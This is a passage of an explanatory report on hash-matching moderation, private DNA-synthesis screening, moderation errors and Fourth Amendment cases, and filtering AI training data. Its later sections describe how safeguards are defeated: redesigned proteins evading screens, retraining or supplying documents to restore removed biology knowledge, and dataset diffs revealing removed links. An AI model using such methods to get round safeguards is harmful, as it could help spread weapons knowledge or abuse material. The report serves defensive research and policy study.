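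The Google design uses cryptographic hashes, because a user can't usefully contest a match that an attacker might have forged. It therefore misses altered copies. Apple's design catches them using NeuralHash, which also produces false matches. Thomas and colleagues take no position on whether anyone should deploy their protocols.

### Screening DNA orders

A laboratory can order DNA by sending its sequence, a string of the letters A, C, G and T, to a company that manufactures it. Many of these companies screen orders against a list of hazards to avoid making parts of dangerous organisms. Both the order and the list may need to stay secret, because the order may be a trade secret and a malicious person could learn what to look for from a list that includes newly recognised hazards.

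SecureDNA, a non-profit screening service based in Switzerland, hides both the customer's order and the list of hazards. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works. Software at the manufacturer cuts an order into overlapping windows, the shortest 30 letters long. An order of 1,000 letters contains 971 windows of that length. The software also translates the DNA into the protein it would produce and cuts that into windows, because different DNA can encode the same protein.

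The software must then hash each window with a secret key it doesn't hold. It disguises the window and sends it to several key servers, each holding only a share of the key. Suppose a window corresponds to the number 5 and the software disguises it by multiplying by 3, giving 15. The secret key is 7, split into shares of 4 and 3. One server returns 4 × 15 = 60 and the other 3 × 15 = 45. The software adds the answers to get 105 and divides by its own 3, leaving 35, which is 7 × 5. It gets this result without sending the 5 to either server or receiving the 7.

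The software sends the finished hashes to a database of hazards, which SecureDNA has hashed with the same key. The database returns any matches, and the manufacturer can then refuse the order or investigate it. Unlike in Apple's system, the side that submits the items gets the result.

The key matters because biological sequences are easier to guess than photographs. Public databases contain the genomes of most known organisms. If SecureDNA used an ordinary hash, anyone who stole the list could hash every window in those databases and see which ones matched. With a secret key, a thief would also need help from the key servers, which can limit the number of requests.

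Baum and colleagues ran the system on 67 million letters of DNA ordered from manufacturers in the United States, Europe and China. These orders test for false alarms better than made-up sequences would, because they reflect what ordinary customers buy. They are a weaker test for missed hazards, since hardly any of those customers would have been trying to evade the screening.

Other developers publish their screening tools. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation in Geneva, offers the Common Mechanism, a free, open-source program that compares orders with known sequences. A manufacturer can run it on its own computers, so the order stays private without any cryptography. Outsiders can see exactly what the program covers and correct its mistakes, but malicious users can also study it and privately test a design as many times as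 they like. An open tool is therefore well suited to hazards already in public databases, but poorly suited to hazards that few people know about.

### Redesigned proteins and tiered access

Both kinds of screening work best when a dangerous order resembles something known. AI protein design tools make that resemblance less certain, because they can change much of a protein's sequence while trying to preserve its shape, and therefore perhaps its function. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Science, 2025), Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues tested how much this matters.

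The team, led by Microsoft researchers, used openly available AI tools to produce more than 70,000 redesigned versions of 72 proteins of concern. They converted the redesigned proteins into DNA sequences and ran the sequences through four screening tools, which couldn't reliably detect them. After the team worked with the tools' developers on improvements, the tools caught an average of about 97 percent of the versions that seemed most likely to keep working.

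The team did all of this on computers and made none of the proteins, so nobody knows how many of the 70,000 would have worked, or whether the missed 3 percent include any that would. The result is still good evidence that the tools had a gap, because they are supposed to flag suspicious orders before anyone makes the proteins.

Publishing the full data would have helped other developers test their tools, but it would also have given away a collection of sequences designed to pass the screens. The team therefore kept the sensitive data and code out of the paper and gave them to IBBIS, which sorts the material into tiers by how dangerous it could be. Researchers requesting access must say who they are, where they work and what they plan to do with the material. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request, and successful applicants sign agreements that include a duty of confidentiality.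 IBBIS can release material that is no longer sensitive, and the arrangement includes a procedure for handing over to another organisation if IBBIS closes.

This gives qualified outsiders a way to check the findings, which GIFCT has not offered for its database. The independence is imperfect because IBBIS staff and developers of the screening tools helped write the study. A committee can also refuse critics as well as criminals, so its value depends on whether it publishes how many requests it refuses and why.

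### Matching items and matching meanings

All these protocols compare one fixed value with another. In Apple's system, two photos match only if their NeuralHashes are identical, so the hash function has to give similar pictures the same hash before the cryptography starts. Kulshrestha and Mayer's *Identifying Harmful Media in End-to-End Encrypted Communication* explores private matching that tolerates small differences between hashes, but this method still measures how similar two hashes are.

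SecureDNA accounts for altered sequences by adding likely variants of its hazards to the list in advance. This is possible because the windows are short and the alphabet is small. Proteins are built from 20 kinds of amino acid, so a window of 20 amino acids has 380 variants that differ in one place and 68,590 that differ in two. A computer can list those and predict which ones might still work. But Wittmann and colleagues showed how much a redesigned protein can differ from its original.

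Recognising meaning without revealing the detector is much harder than exact matching. *SoK* (2023), Scheffler and Mayer's survey of moderation in encrypted services, found that private systems for exact matching took a millisecond to two seconds per check and almost never produced a false match. Those based on machine learning typically took half a second to ten seconds and wrongly flagged 1 to 10 percent of harmless items. Written instructions have no fixed length and no small set of possible substitutions, so nobody could list their rewordings in advance the way SecureDNA lists variants of a protein window.

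## Documented errors and court rulings

Scheffler and colleagues designed protocols that would notify users of false matches on their own files and let outsiders check a hidden list. The lists in the cases below had no such checks, and people found the mistakes because a post, a web page or an account disappeared.

### A cartoon in Meta's matching bank

In September 2020, during protests over a police killing, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon that imitated the national police crest and showed three officers beating someone on the ground. Meta deleted the cartoon sixteen months later.

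Meta keeps its own hash lists, called Media Matching Service banks, for different kinds of forbidden content. In *Colombian police cartoon* (2022), the Oversight Board, which hears appeals against Meta's moderation decisions, found that a reviewer had mistakenly put a cartoon into a bank for criminal organisations. Meta's software then deleted identical copies. Meta says two reviewers must agree before an item goes into this kind of bank, so the second check must have failed too.

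Users appealed 215 of the removals and won 210 of the appeals, about 98 percent. The entry stayed in the bank anyway, because a successful appeal restored only the post. The user who brought the case lost the first appeal when Meta kept the post down, this time citing its rule against inciting violence. Meta later admitted that both the removal and the appeal decision were wrong.

Meta's system for catching such errors alerted an engineering team to the removals and successful appeals at about the time the post came down, but a month later nobody had reviewed the entry. Meta restored the remaining copies and canceled the penalties it had put on users' accounts only after the Board took up the case.

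The 98 percent figure comes from appeals over a single picture, so it isn't an error rate for the bank. The Board also learned how many copies Meta had removed, but Meta barred it from publishing the number.

Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, last updated in June 2023, describes an "appeals circuit breaker" that suspends a bank entry after a small number of successful appeals so that staff can review it again. Meta expected more of its teams to adopt it. The company declined to publish how many wrong entries each bank contains, arguing that such figures could confuse people without more context.

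The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT 2022), a US civil liberties group, thought the bank was probably Meta's own but could not tell whether Meta's banks included GIFCT's hashes. The case is therefore evidence about one company's list. The same mistake would have been harder to notice in a shared database. If ten companies had each received a tenth of those appeals, each would have seen about 20 complaints without knowing about the rest, and GIFCT's members rarely comment on one another's entries.

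### A Wikipedia page on the IWF's blacklist

In December 2008, the IWF added a Wikipedia page to its blacklist of web addresses, which British internet providers use to block abuse images. The page was about *Virgin Killer*, a 1976 album by the German rock band Scorpions. The original cover shows a naked girl partly obscured by what looks like a cracked camera lens, according to The Register's *IWF pulls Wikipedia from child porn blacklist* (2008).

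*Wikipedia blocked over concerns of child pornography* (2009), an article in Wikipedia's newspaper, The Signpost, reports the IWF's claim that 95 percent of Britain's residential internet providers used its blacklist. Some customers who tried to open the blocked Wikipedia page got a fake "not found" error, and others got a blank page. Many British users also couldn't edit any Wikipedia page, and iTnews' *IWF backs down on Wikipedia censorship* reported that the whole site had become very slow.

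Wikipedia objected, and the IWF started its appeals procedure. On 9 December, four days after providers began blocking the page, the IWF took it off the list. In a statement that ISPreview reprinted, the IWF still said the picture potentially broke the Protection of Children Act 1978. It reversed the listing because the picture had existed for so long and was so widely available. It also said it would not list other copies on foreign sites.

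*Why the IWF was wrong to lift its ban*, an editorial from the legal news service Out-Law, argued that the IWF had given in to pressure.

The IWF's assessors had applied the legal test, and its appeals procedure reached the same result. An audit like the one Concentrix did for NCMEC would probably also have confirmed the entry, because its moderators only had to decide whether each item met a legal definition. The dispute was over whether blocking the page made sense, given how many people already owned the album or could see its cover elsewhere.

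The block was easy to notice because it disrupted one of the world's largest websites. Visitors to an obscure site who got a fake "not found" error would probably have assumed the page had moved. The blacklist contained web addresses, so a provider could block this page without blocking other copies of the cover. A hash of the cover would have matched copies at any address.

### Lost evidence of war crimes

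In 2020, Human Rights Watch's *Video Unavailable* reported that 619 of the 5,396 online posts and videos the organisation had cited in its reports since 2007, or 11 percent, were gone. The Syrian Archive, which saves copies of footage from the war in Syria, found that 361,061 of the 1,748,358 YouTube videos it had saved, or 21 percent, were no longer online in June 2020. A sister project for Yemen found that about 14 percent of its YouTube videos were gone.

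These figures include videos that users deleted themselves, so they overstate what the platforms removed. Mnemonic, the organisation behind both archives, had helped to get 650,357 items put back online, which is better evidence of mistakes because the companies reversed their own decisions.

The removals hampered investigations. In July 2019, Nick Waters of Bellingcat, a group that investigates using public sources, found an unusually clear YouTube video of a 2015 airstrike in Yemen that had killed at least 55 civilians. The video showed the bomb falling and enough of the landscape to identify the place. The next day it was gone. The Yemeni Archive had kept a copy, but Waters didn't learn this until 2020. Bellingcat also had to search for replacement copies of much of its evidence about the missile that brought down Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17 over Ukraine.

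Classifiers probably caused more of these losses than hash lists did. YouTube announced in August 2017 that it was using machine learning to find extremist videos. CNN's *YouTube and Syria* (2017) reported that videos Bellingcat's founder, Eliot Higgins, had posted years earlier began to be flagged that July. YouTube suspended his account and later restored it. Human Rights Watch doesn't identify any missing video that matched a hash in GIFCT's database.

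Hash matching could cause the same kind of loss, though. When a militant group posts a film of an execution as propaganda and a human rights worker reposts it as evidence, both copies have the same hash.

Footage that a platform blocks at upload is the hardest to recover. Police can ask a company to hand over a deleted video if they know it existed, but nobody knows to ask for one that was never published. The International Criminal Court can't compel foreign companies to hand over material and has to ask national police to obtain it. Human Rights Watch proposed an independent archive that would keep removed material for investigators, partly on the model of NCMEC, which can legally hold abuse images indefinitely.

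### A father's photographs

In February 2021, a father in San Francisco photographed his toddler's swollen genitals to track the problem. A nurse then asked the family to send pictures before a video appointment. The father's phone backed the photos up to Google, which disabled his account two days after he took them. The New York Times' *A dad took photos of his naked toddler for the doctor* (2022) told his story, using only his first name, Mark.

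Mark lost more than a decade of emails, contacts and photos. Google was also his phone company, so he lost his phone number and couldn't get the security codes for his other accounts. The San Francisco police used a warrant to get everything in his Google account, then concluded that no crime had occurred. The investigator had tried to contact him, but his phone number and email address no longer worked. Mark sent Google the police report, but Google still refused to restore the account.

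Google flagged the photos with a classifier it had introduced in 2018 to recognise previously unseen abuse images. A hash list could not have caught them, since Mark had only just taken them. Google told the newspaper that a human moderator would then have checked the photos. The moderator could see what they showed but not why a parent had taken them. Google later said that its reviewers had not noticed any rash or redness, and that it had found another video in the account, of a young child in bed with an unclothed woman. Mark thought the video probably showed a private family moment.

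The Times found a second case, in Houston, where Google disabled another father's account after he photographed his son for a paediatrician. The police cleared him too, and he didn't get his account back either.

A wrong entry on a hash list affects everyone who has the listed picture. Their complaints are all about the same file, so a company can spot the pattern and stop the harm by removing one entry. A classifier's mistakes involve different pictures belonging to people who don't know one another. Google could retrain the classifier to ignore medical photos, but it might then miss real abuse that looks similar.

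These cases don't show how often errors happen. According to Techdirt's *Horrifying*, there were few good public examples of false positives before the Times published its article. Errors may have been rare, or few people may want to tell a journalist that Google suspected them of child abuse. The two fathers' troubles began a day apart, which hints at further cases, but the reporter found the second by looking for stories like the first. Journalists and campaigners also look for failures and rarely report correct matches. To get a reliable error rate, outsiders would have to check a random sample of a company's matches.

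### Opening a matched file without a warrant

Mark suffered because a company searched his private files and reported him. An AI developer that filters its own training data doesn't close accounts or report people to the police, so it doesn't cause this kind of harm unless the data includes customers' private files. Wrong entries in a list would still make the developer delete text that it should have kept. It might also take longer than Meta to notice them, because the author of a deleted page gets no notice and has nothing to appeal.

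American courts have mostly dealt with searches of private files. The Fourth Amendment generally requires the police to get a warrant before they search someone's property. It restricts the government but not private companies, so Google may scan its customers' files. Under the private search doctrine, the police may then look at whatever the company has already looked at without a warrant. Two Supreme Court cases define the doctrine's limits.

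In *Jacobsen* (1984), FedEx workers opened a damaged package and found bags of white powder. They closed it and called drug agents, who reopened it without a warrant. The court allowed this because the agents learned nothing from reopening the package that the workers didn't already know. In *Walter* (1980), a company delivered boxes of film to the wrong recipient, who read the labels and held a film up to the light but couldn't make out what it showed. FBI agents then watched the films on a projector. The court ruled that the agents needed a warrant because they saw far more than the recipient had.

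If a Google employee looked at an abuse picture in one customer's account last year, and Google's software now finds a file with a matching hash in another customer's account, it's unclear whether Google has already seen the second customer's file.

In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), the federal appeals court for the Tenth Circuit held that NCMEC is a government body, or at least acts as the government's agent, when it opens reported files. In the states that court covers, the Fourth Amendment can therefore apply before a report reaches the police. AOL's software had matched one of the four pictures attached to an email, and NCMEC's analyst opened the email and all four pictures.

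Federal appeals courts disagree on whether a hash match lets police open a file without a warrant. The Fifth Circuit (2018) and the Sixth Circuit (2020) held that police need no warrant if the file exactly matches one that a company employee has already seen. The Ninth Circuit in *United States v. Wilson* (2021) and the Second Circuit in *United States v. Maher* (2024) held that police need a warrant if nobody at the company has opened the defendant's own file.

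The Fourth Circuit's *United States of America v. Nico Aaron Lowers* (2026) joined them in March. Google's software had matched all 156 files in an account. A Google employee opened 31 of them, and a detective later opened at least three of the others without a warrant. The judges gave several reasons for ruling this unlawful:

- A hash is a meaningless string of characters, and the detective learned much more by looking at the pictures.
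- Privacy rights are personal, so Google's look at a stranger's file did not reduce Lowers's rights in his own.
- The match could have been false, or the original reviewer could have mislabelled the listed picture, so the detective risked seeing something private and legal.

The last reason depends on the kind of hash. If the match is cryptographic, the two files are almost certainly identical, and the Sixth Circuit's view that Google has in effect already seen the picture is hard to fault on technical grounds. The personal-rights argument still applies, but it is a legal one. If the match is perceptual, the file may be an altered copy or a different picture.

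Google's affidavit in the Lowers case mentioned "exact or very similar" pictures. The trial judge nevertheless called the matching "exceedingly reliable", with no evidence in the case about its accuracy. On appeal, the government's lawyer cited an error rate of less than one in 9.2 quintillion, but conceded that the figure came from sources in other cases. That rate is about 450 million times lower than the one Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel measured for PhotoDNA on portraits. Google's hash function is different and may be more accurate, but the Fourth Circuit put the burden of proving this on the government.

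In July 2026, the D.C. Circuit considered inexact matches in *United States of America v. Stephen Johnson*. Google's video system can flag a file if any part of it matches part of a listed video, even when the rest is harmless. The judges knew of no court that had applied the private search doctrine to an inexact match, and they declined to be the first. If an hour-long home video contained ten seconds of a listed video, an officer who opened the file would see the whole hour, though Google's employees had seen only the listed video.

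A wrong listing can also lead the police to legal pictures. In *United States v. Holmes*, a 2024 Ninth Circuit ruling that the Fourth Circuit has cited, Facebook had reported two pictures after a hash match, and an FBI agent opened them without a warrant. The pictures did not meet the federal definition of CSAM. A child-protection worker also told Human Rights Watch that NCMEC had sometimes added wrong hashes and wrongly alerted the police. That is one person's account, but Concentrix found 50 items on NCMEC's list that fell outside the definition.

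Even where the police broke the rules, the evidence has usually survived. Judges exclude unlawfully obtained evidence mainly to deter police misconduct, and they make exceptions when exclusion would do little to deter it. Four recent appeals ended this way:

| Case | Did police need a warrant to open the file? | Why the evidence stayed in |
|---|---|---|
| *Maher* (Second Circuit, 2024) | Yes | The police had acted in good faith |
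| *Lowers* (Fourth Circuit, 2026) | Yes | Months and several other steps separated the unlawful search from the evidence |
| *Johnson* (D.C. Circuit, 2026) | The court assumed so without deciding | The detective later asked a magistrate judge, who told him that he didn't need one |
| *Braun* (Seventh Circuit, 2026) | The government didn't dispute it | The application for a search warrant was strong enough without the descriptions of the pictures |

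In the last case, by contrast, a trial court first ruled that the officers had acted unlawfully and had no good-faith excuse, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *Eastern District holds that investigators violated 4th Amendment* (2025). The appeals judges based their decision instead on the reliability of Microsoft and Google as sources, a suspicious file name, and an earlier report about Braun's online chats with young girls, according to the opinion reprinted in Law.co's *United States v. Peter J. Braun* (2026).

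Police found abuse material in each of these cases, so the cases provide little evidence about what happens to innocent people. Someone whose file turns out to be harmless is more likely to end up like Mark, with a closed investigation and no trial at which to challenge the search.

The police can avoid the problem by getting a warrant before they open a file, and the Second Circuit thought that a hash match may well be enough to justify one. But in the Braun case, the government conceded that a company's report alone would not justify searching the suspect's home. A company can also avoid the problem by having an employee look at each match before reporting it.

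### Why US companies scan voluntarily

Federal law requires a US company to report abuse material that it knows about, but does not require it to search for any. Google sent NCMEC 547,875 such reports in 2020. Google has commercial reasons to scan, since users may leave a service that becomes known for abuse material.

The government has its own reason to keep scanning voluntary, since a mandate could make offenders harder to convict. If Congress ordered Google to scan every account, defendants could argue that Google was searching on the government's behalf and that the Fourth Amendment applied to the scan. A warrant requires evidence against a particular person or place, so no judge could properly issue one for every customer. If courts agreed with the defendants, prosecutors could lose evidence they can use today.

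It's uncertain whether courts would accept compulsory scanning. In a separate opinion in the Johnson case, Judge Randolph compared Google's software to a dog trained to smell drugs. The Supreme Court allows police to use such dogs without a warrant because they reveal only whether something illegal is present. A supporter of compulsory scanning could say the same of a hash match. The Fourth Circuit rejected the comparison, but its ruling was about a detective looking at pictures, and a scan that reveals only a match is less intrusive. The comparison weakens as the match threshold loosens, because a larger share of alerts will be about legal pictures.

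Randolph also relied on the fact that Google had chosen to scan and had told its customers so. In his view, Johnson could not reasonably expect privacy for illegal files on such a service. He contrasted this with *Chatrie*, a June 2026 Supreme Court case in which one justice wrote that the government had "enlisted Google to search" a suspect's location data. Compulsory scanning would be much more like the search in *Chatrie*.

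A drawback of voluntary scanning is that a company can stop whenever it likes or introduce end-to-end encryption. British law doesn't have the Fourth Amendment obstacle to mandatory scanning, which is one reason Ofcom can push companies towards hash matching when US regulators can't easily do so. A law requiring AI developers to filter their own training data wouldn't face that obstacle either, because the developers would not be searching anyone else's files.

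## Experiments in filtering AI training data

Hash lists have been tested on AI training data in one large public trial. In 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory used them to search the LAION-5B dataset for abuse images. Developers had trained the Stable Diffusion image generators on parts of that dataset. Later experiments in filtering out weapons knowledge used classifiers and lists of terms instead, and their results are harder to interpret.

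### Abuse images in LAION-5B

LAION, a non-profit research organisation, compiled LAION-5B in 2022, a list of about 5.8 billion links to pictures on the public web, with a caption for each. Anyone who trains a model on it has to download the pictures from the links. LAION had tried to keep illegal material out with an image-recognition model and a set of keywords. Thiel thought this method was weak, partly because such a model cannot apply legal categories like "under age".

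*Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) used PhotoDNA, cryptographic hashes, a search for similar pictures and a classifier to look for abuse images. US law prevented Thiel from viewing suspected images himself. He described the steps in an interview, *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* (Hendrix, 2023).

Thiel started with the entries that LAION's classifier had rated most likely to be explicit and sent their links to Microsoft's PhotoDNA service. The service fetched and checked each picture, so Stanford didn't have to download it. He passed the matches to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P), a charity whose staff are allowed to view such material, and the staff confirmed or rejected each match.

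Thiel used the confirmed matches to find more. LAION-5B includes an embedding for each picture, a list of numbers representing what it depicts. Pictures of similar things have similar embeddings, so Thiel could look for entries close to a confirmed match and send those to PhotoDNA too. In one segment of the dataset, searching this way from 27 matches returned 2,773 results, according to MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse*. For pictures that PhotoDNA didn't recognise, he used a classifier from Thorn and sent the highest-scoring links to C3P. He also compared the dataset's cryptographic hashes with a list from NCMEC.

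Thiel found 3,226 suspected entries, and outside organizations confirmed 1,008 of them, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023). The true number was certainly higher. About 30 percent of the links he checked no longer worked, although people who had downloaded the dataset earlier might still have had the images. He could also check only the most likely links, because PhotoDNA's service accepted only about five requests a second by default, and checking all 5.8 billion links at that rate would have taken about 37 years.

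The search could find an unhashed abuse image only if the image resembled a confirmed one or scored highly on Thorn's classifier, and C3P then recognised it as abuse. Thiel's "gut feeling" was that the dataset contained two to five times as much abuse material as he had found.

### The cleaned version of LAION-5B

LAION withdrew the dataset in December 2023. Cleaning it was difficult because its public version history would show which links LAION had removed, so deleting only the links to abuse images would have given offenders a list of where to find them. Thiel came to think that trimming the dataset wasn't enough and that websites should stop hosting it.

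In August 2024 LAION released Re-LAION-5B, a cleaned version of LAION-5B (LAION, 2024). The IWF supplied 2.2 million hashes, C3P 14 million, and Thiel 3,114 from his own search. LAION had calculated cryptographic hashes of the pictures in early 2023, so it could compare them with these lists without opening any links. It removed 2,236 matches and hid these deletions among millions of others.

The IWF's hashes matched 18 entries, C3P's matched 1,129 and Thiel's matched 1,714. These figures add up to 2,861, more than the total of 2,236 links, probably because some entries matched more than one list, although LAION doesn't explain the difference. If so, the two charities' 16.2 million hashes matched at most 1,147 of the links, and nearly half matched only Thiel's much shorter list.

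This is probably because LAION used cryptographic hashes, which miss altered copies. Thiel had searched the dataset itself with tools that tolerate more alteration, so his hashes were more likely to match the versions it contained. LAION calls 2,236 a "strict upper bound" on the links to abuse images that its partners knew about in July 2024, but that bound doesn't cover altered copies or images that nobody had reported.

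To hide the 2,236 matched links, LAION also removed about 65 million entries that its classifier had rated almost certainly explicit and whose text contained suspicious keywords. A second version leaves out 176 million entries. Someone who compares the old dataset with the first cleaned version would find roughly one matched link in every 29,000 removed. LAION considers this safe, but the removed entries aren't a random sample of the web, and LAION doesn't report testing how easily someone could narrow them down to the matched links.

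Even a perfect cleaning of the dataset would not have changed existing models, and Thiel estimated that people had already built thousands of models on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Removing the images from the training data also doesn't necessarily stop a model from producing new ones, because it can combine what it has learned about children with what it has learned about sexual activity.

### Training a model without dual-use biology

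O'Brien and colleagues tested whether filtering training data prevents a language model from learning dual-use biology and whether the effect lasts. Their final filter list of 6,178 terms caught 98 percent of the labelled test documents on dual-use topics, but about half of the documents it flagged were harmless.

The stronger of their two main filters used only the list and deleted every document with at least two listed terms. It removed 8.4 percent of the 410 million documents in the main stage of training and 9.4 percent of those in a shorter final stage, which contained more scientific text. The weaker filter differed only in that final stage, where the classifier was also used to keep harmless documents that contained listed terms. This reduced the share removed to 5 percent. The team set the classifier's threshold at about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1 because they would rather lose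 harmless documents than keep hazardous ones.

They then trained models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned. They measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions that experts wrote as a harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge. Each question has four possible answers, so guessing would score about 25 percent.

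The test was flawed because always choosing the longest answer scored 46 percent, and three other models could often pick the right answer without seeing the question. The team dropped the 405 questions that all three had answered correctly this way, which left 868. They also ran a version in which the model rated each answer separately, so it couldn't compare them.

| Test | No filter | Stronger filter | Weaker filter |
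|---|---|---|---|
| Dual-use biology, multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Dual-use biology, answers rated separately | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

When the models rated each answer separately, those trained on filtered data did about as well as guessing. They beat guessing on multiple choice, either because they knew something or because some shortcuts remained in the questions. Filtering made little difference to scores on general tests of academic knowledge, common sense and reading. The team warn that removing so much text could have effects that standard tests don't measure.

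### Retraining the filtered models

The team then tried to teach its models the missing biology, to see whether the effect of filtering would last. They trained each model on the 24,453 stand-in documents twice, which took about 10,000 steps, 305 million tokens and 17 hours on two processors. The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times as long as models with the best existing protections, which developers add after training. Ordinary retraining on Wikipedia text quickly undid those protections but didn't teach the filtered models the biology.

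O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 training steps isn't much. Someone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands more at little extra cost. They argue that the main obstacle is finding good training text, since experts would have to collect it and real weapons material would be harder to gather than the stand-in documents.

This argument also explains why publishing a filter's results is risky. The team published its models, code and unfiltered training text, but not the filtered version. Anyone with both versions could have identified the removed documents, as Thiel had feared with LAION-5B, and used them for retraining. However, the paper includes the instructions used to generate the term list and a sample of 100 terms. A capable group could use these to build a similar filter and collect similar documents, so withholding the dataset mainly makes this slower and more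 expensive.

Filtering didn't stop the models from using information that someone gave them. In a test of 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, the filtered models answered well when they could read the relevant abstract. A technique called circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its own processing of harmful text, largely prevented this. But none of the defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and gave it the abstract.

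O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone with a search tool good enough to find the right document could simply read it, so the model would add little. This is convincing for a question that one abstract can answer, but less so for a model that can explain the document to a beginner or combine it with others. Their test didn't measure those abilities.

They also added false information about biology to the training text, hoping the model would learn wrong answers. This didn't improve on filtering, and further training on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores. The team suspect that even false text about biology helped the models exploit patterns in the questions.

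### Anthropic's and OpenAI's filters

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic compared six ways to detect CBRN text, including two that used the "canary" model:

- a small language model trained on labelled examples
- a large model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with written instructions on what to flag
- a canary model made by further training on harmful documents
- a canary model made by showing a model harmful documents as examples
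- a simple classifier based on pairs of neighbouring words
- a list of names to search for

The researchers scored every detector except the list of names on F1, which combines the share of harmful documents a detector catches with the share of its flags that are correct. A perfect detector scores 1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best with 0.96, and the small model scored 0.94. Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole training set, so the researchers tried using the small model first and Sonnet as a second check.

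The combination failed, and models trained on the text it had filtered did slightly better on the harmful questions than models trained on unfiltered text. Chen and colleagues think this may be because the test documents, which language models had written, differed too much from real web pages. The small model alone worked better, and adding the list of names didn't consistently help.

The term list that O'Brien and colleagues used had F1 scores of only 0.61 to 0.73 on different test documents, yet filtering with it removed much of the target knowledge. A detector's test score is therefore a poor guide to its effect on a trained model. To measure that effect, a developer has to train models with and without the filter and compare them.

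Chen and colleagues filtered training data with a small classifier. Filtering lowered accuracy on the harmful questions from 33.7 to 30.8 percent. Guessing gives 25 percent, so the unfiltered model scored 8.7 points above chance and the filtered one 5.8, a relative reduction of 33 percent. They found no significant loss in general knowledge, science, prose, code or mathematics.

The absolute change is only 2.9 points, because the unfiltered model knew little of this material. We can't tell from this experiment how much a filter would remove from a model that knew a lot. By the same calculation, the filters that O'Brien and colleagues used reduced the score above chance by 42 to 46 percent on the full set of biology questions. Chen and colleagues don't report what share of the text they removed, so it's unclear whether their filter was less effective or just less strict. They left retraining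 for future work.

Anthropic published the methods and scores. Chen and colleagues don't offer the classifier, the list of names or the filtered text, and they don't give a reason.

OpenAI's reuse of GPT-4o's CBRN filter for *gpt-oss* is the closest known case to borrowing a filter, although both models belong to the same company. It suggests that a filter can be used beyond the model it was made for, but it doesn't show how well the filter worked the second time. O'Brien and colleagues reviewed public statements about filtering from several large developers, including OpenAI, and found no precise details of what the companies had removed, how much, or how they had judged the result.

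### Finer filters

Rathi and Radford tested token filtering on medicine, which is safe to study and easy to measure. Token filtering reduced medical ability as much as removing whole documents did, with less harm to other abilities. The effect was greater in larger models. For their largest models, they report a 7,000-fold "compute slowdown", meaning that reaching a given level in medicine would take about 7,000 times as much training computation as without the filter. They could still train the filtered models to respond appropriately to medical questions.

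Glarou and Jaggi went further and suppressed medical knowledge during pretraining. They alternated normal training steps, which make a model better at predicting text, with steps that made it worse at predicting medical text. An attacker then needed more than 20 times as much medical text as with filtering alone to make a one-billion-parameter model predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered one. A developer who used this method to suppress weapons knowledge would have to keep the hazardous text and train on it, whereas a filter lets the developer discard it.

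Another method limits the damage from documents that a filter misses. In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), researchers reserved part of a model for the unwanted subject and directed what the model learned from labelled documents into that part, which they could then remove. Unlabelled documents on the subject mostly changed the reserved part too. On Wikipedia articles, the method removed biology with less loss of other knowledge than either of two filters, one that deleted only biology articles and one that also deleted articles on medicine, chemistry and earth science.

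All three teams published their code, which is much easier when the unwanted subject is ordinary medicine or biology.

### Where filtering fails

Filtering has worked less well on images. *No Safe Dose* (2026) trained image generators only on pictures that a safety filter had judged safe. The models still produced unsafe pictures, at a rate of 23.1 percent when the training pictures came from the real web. Further training on safe pictures raised the rate, in one model from 16.6 to 25.3 percent. The increase was smaller in models whose pretraining data included some unsafe pictures.

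O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the results differ because precise scientific facts appear in relatively few documents, and a model that never sees those documents can't easily work the facts out. A model can pick up rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests from almost anything, since neither depends on precise facts. O'Brien and colleagues tested language models that another team had trained on text filtered for toxic and harmful content, and these weren't consistently harder to retrain than unfiltered models. Unsafe pictures may be similar, since a generator can assemble one from harmless parts.

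This explanation doesn't cover every failure. According to the review *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), filtering seems to work for whole fields of science or engineering but not for niche scientific topics, even though these also consist of facts. A model may be able to work out the missing facts from related literature. Developers would rather remove a small part of biology than 8 percent of their documents, but the evidence that narrow filters work is weaker.

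The same review notes that some harmful and useful skills are nearly identical, such as attacking and defending computer systems. Nobody knows how well filtering could separate them.

### Larger models and borrowed filters

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls filtering one of the most durable defences available and states that it does not reduce performance on unrelated tasks. This fairly summarises the published tests, but the models tested were small. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training their models once they scored 50 percent on the full biology test, and say the models can't compete with other open models of similar size. Anthropic describes its model only as medium-sized.

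The effect of filtering on the largest models is hard to predict. Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as models grew, and that with enough training computation it could tolerate labelling mistakes. But their largest model had 1.8 billion parameters, according to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026). A larger model may also learn more from each hazardous document that a filter misses. If a filter caught 98 percent of a million hazardous documents, 20,000 would remain, and a much larger model might learn a lot from them even if a small model learned little.

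Results from language models may not apply to models trained on biological sequences. Developers of these models already filter their data. Evo 2's training data excludes the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, and ESM3-open's excludes a large set of viral proteins.

None of these studies tested a filter from another organisation. O'Brien and colleagues came closest by building their own filter from another team's labelled documents, which researchers can get by registering. Nearly all of those documents were scientific papers. O'Brien's team worried that a classifier trained on them wouldn't recognise the same knowledge in other forms, so they had a language model rewrite some as lectures, exams and articles.

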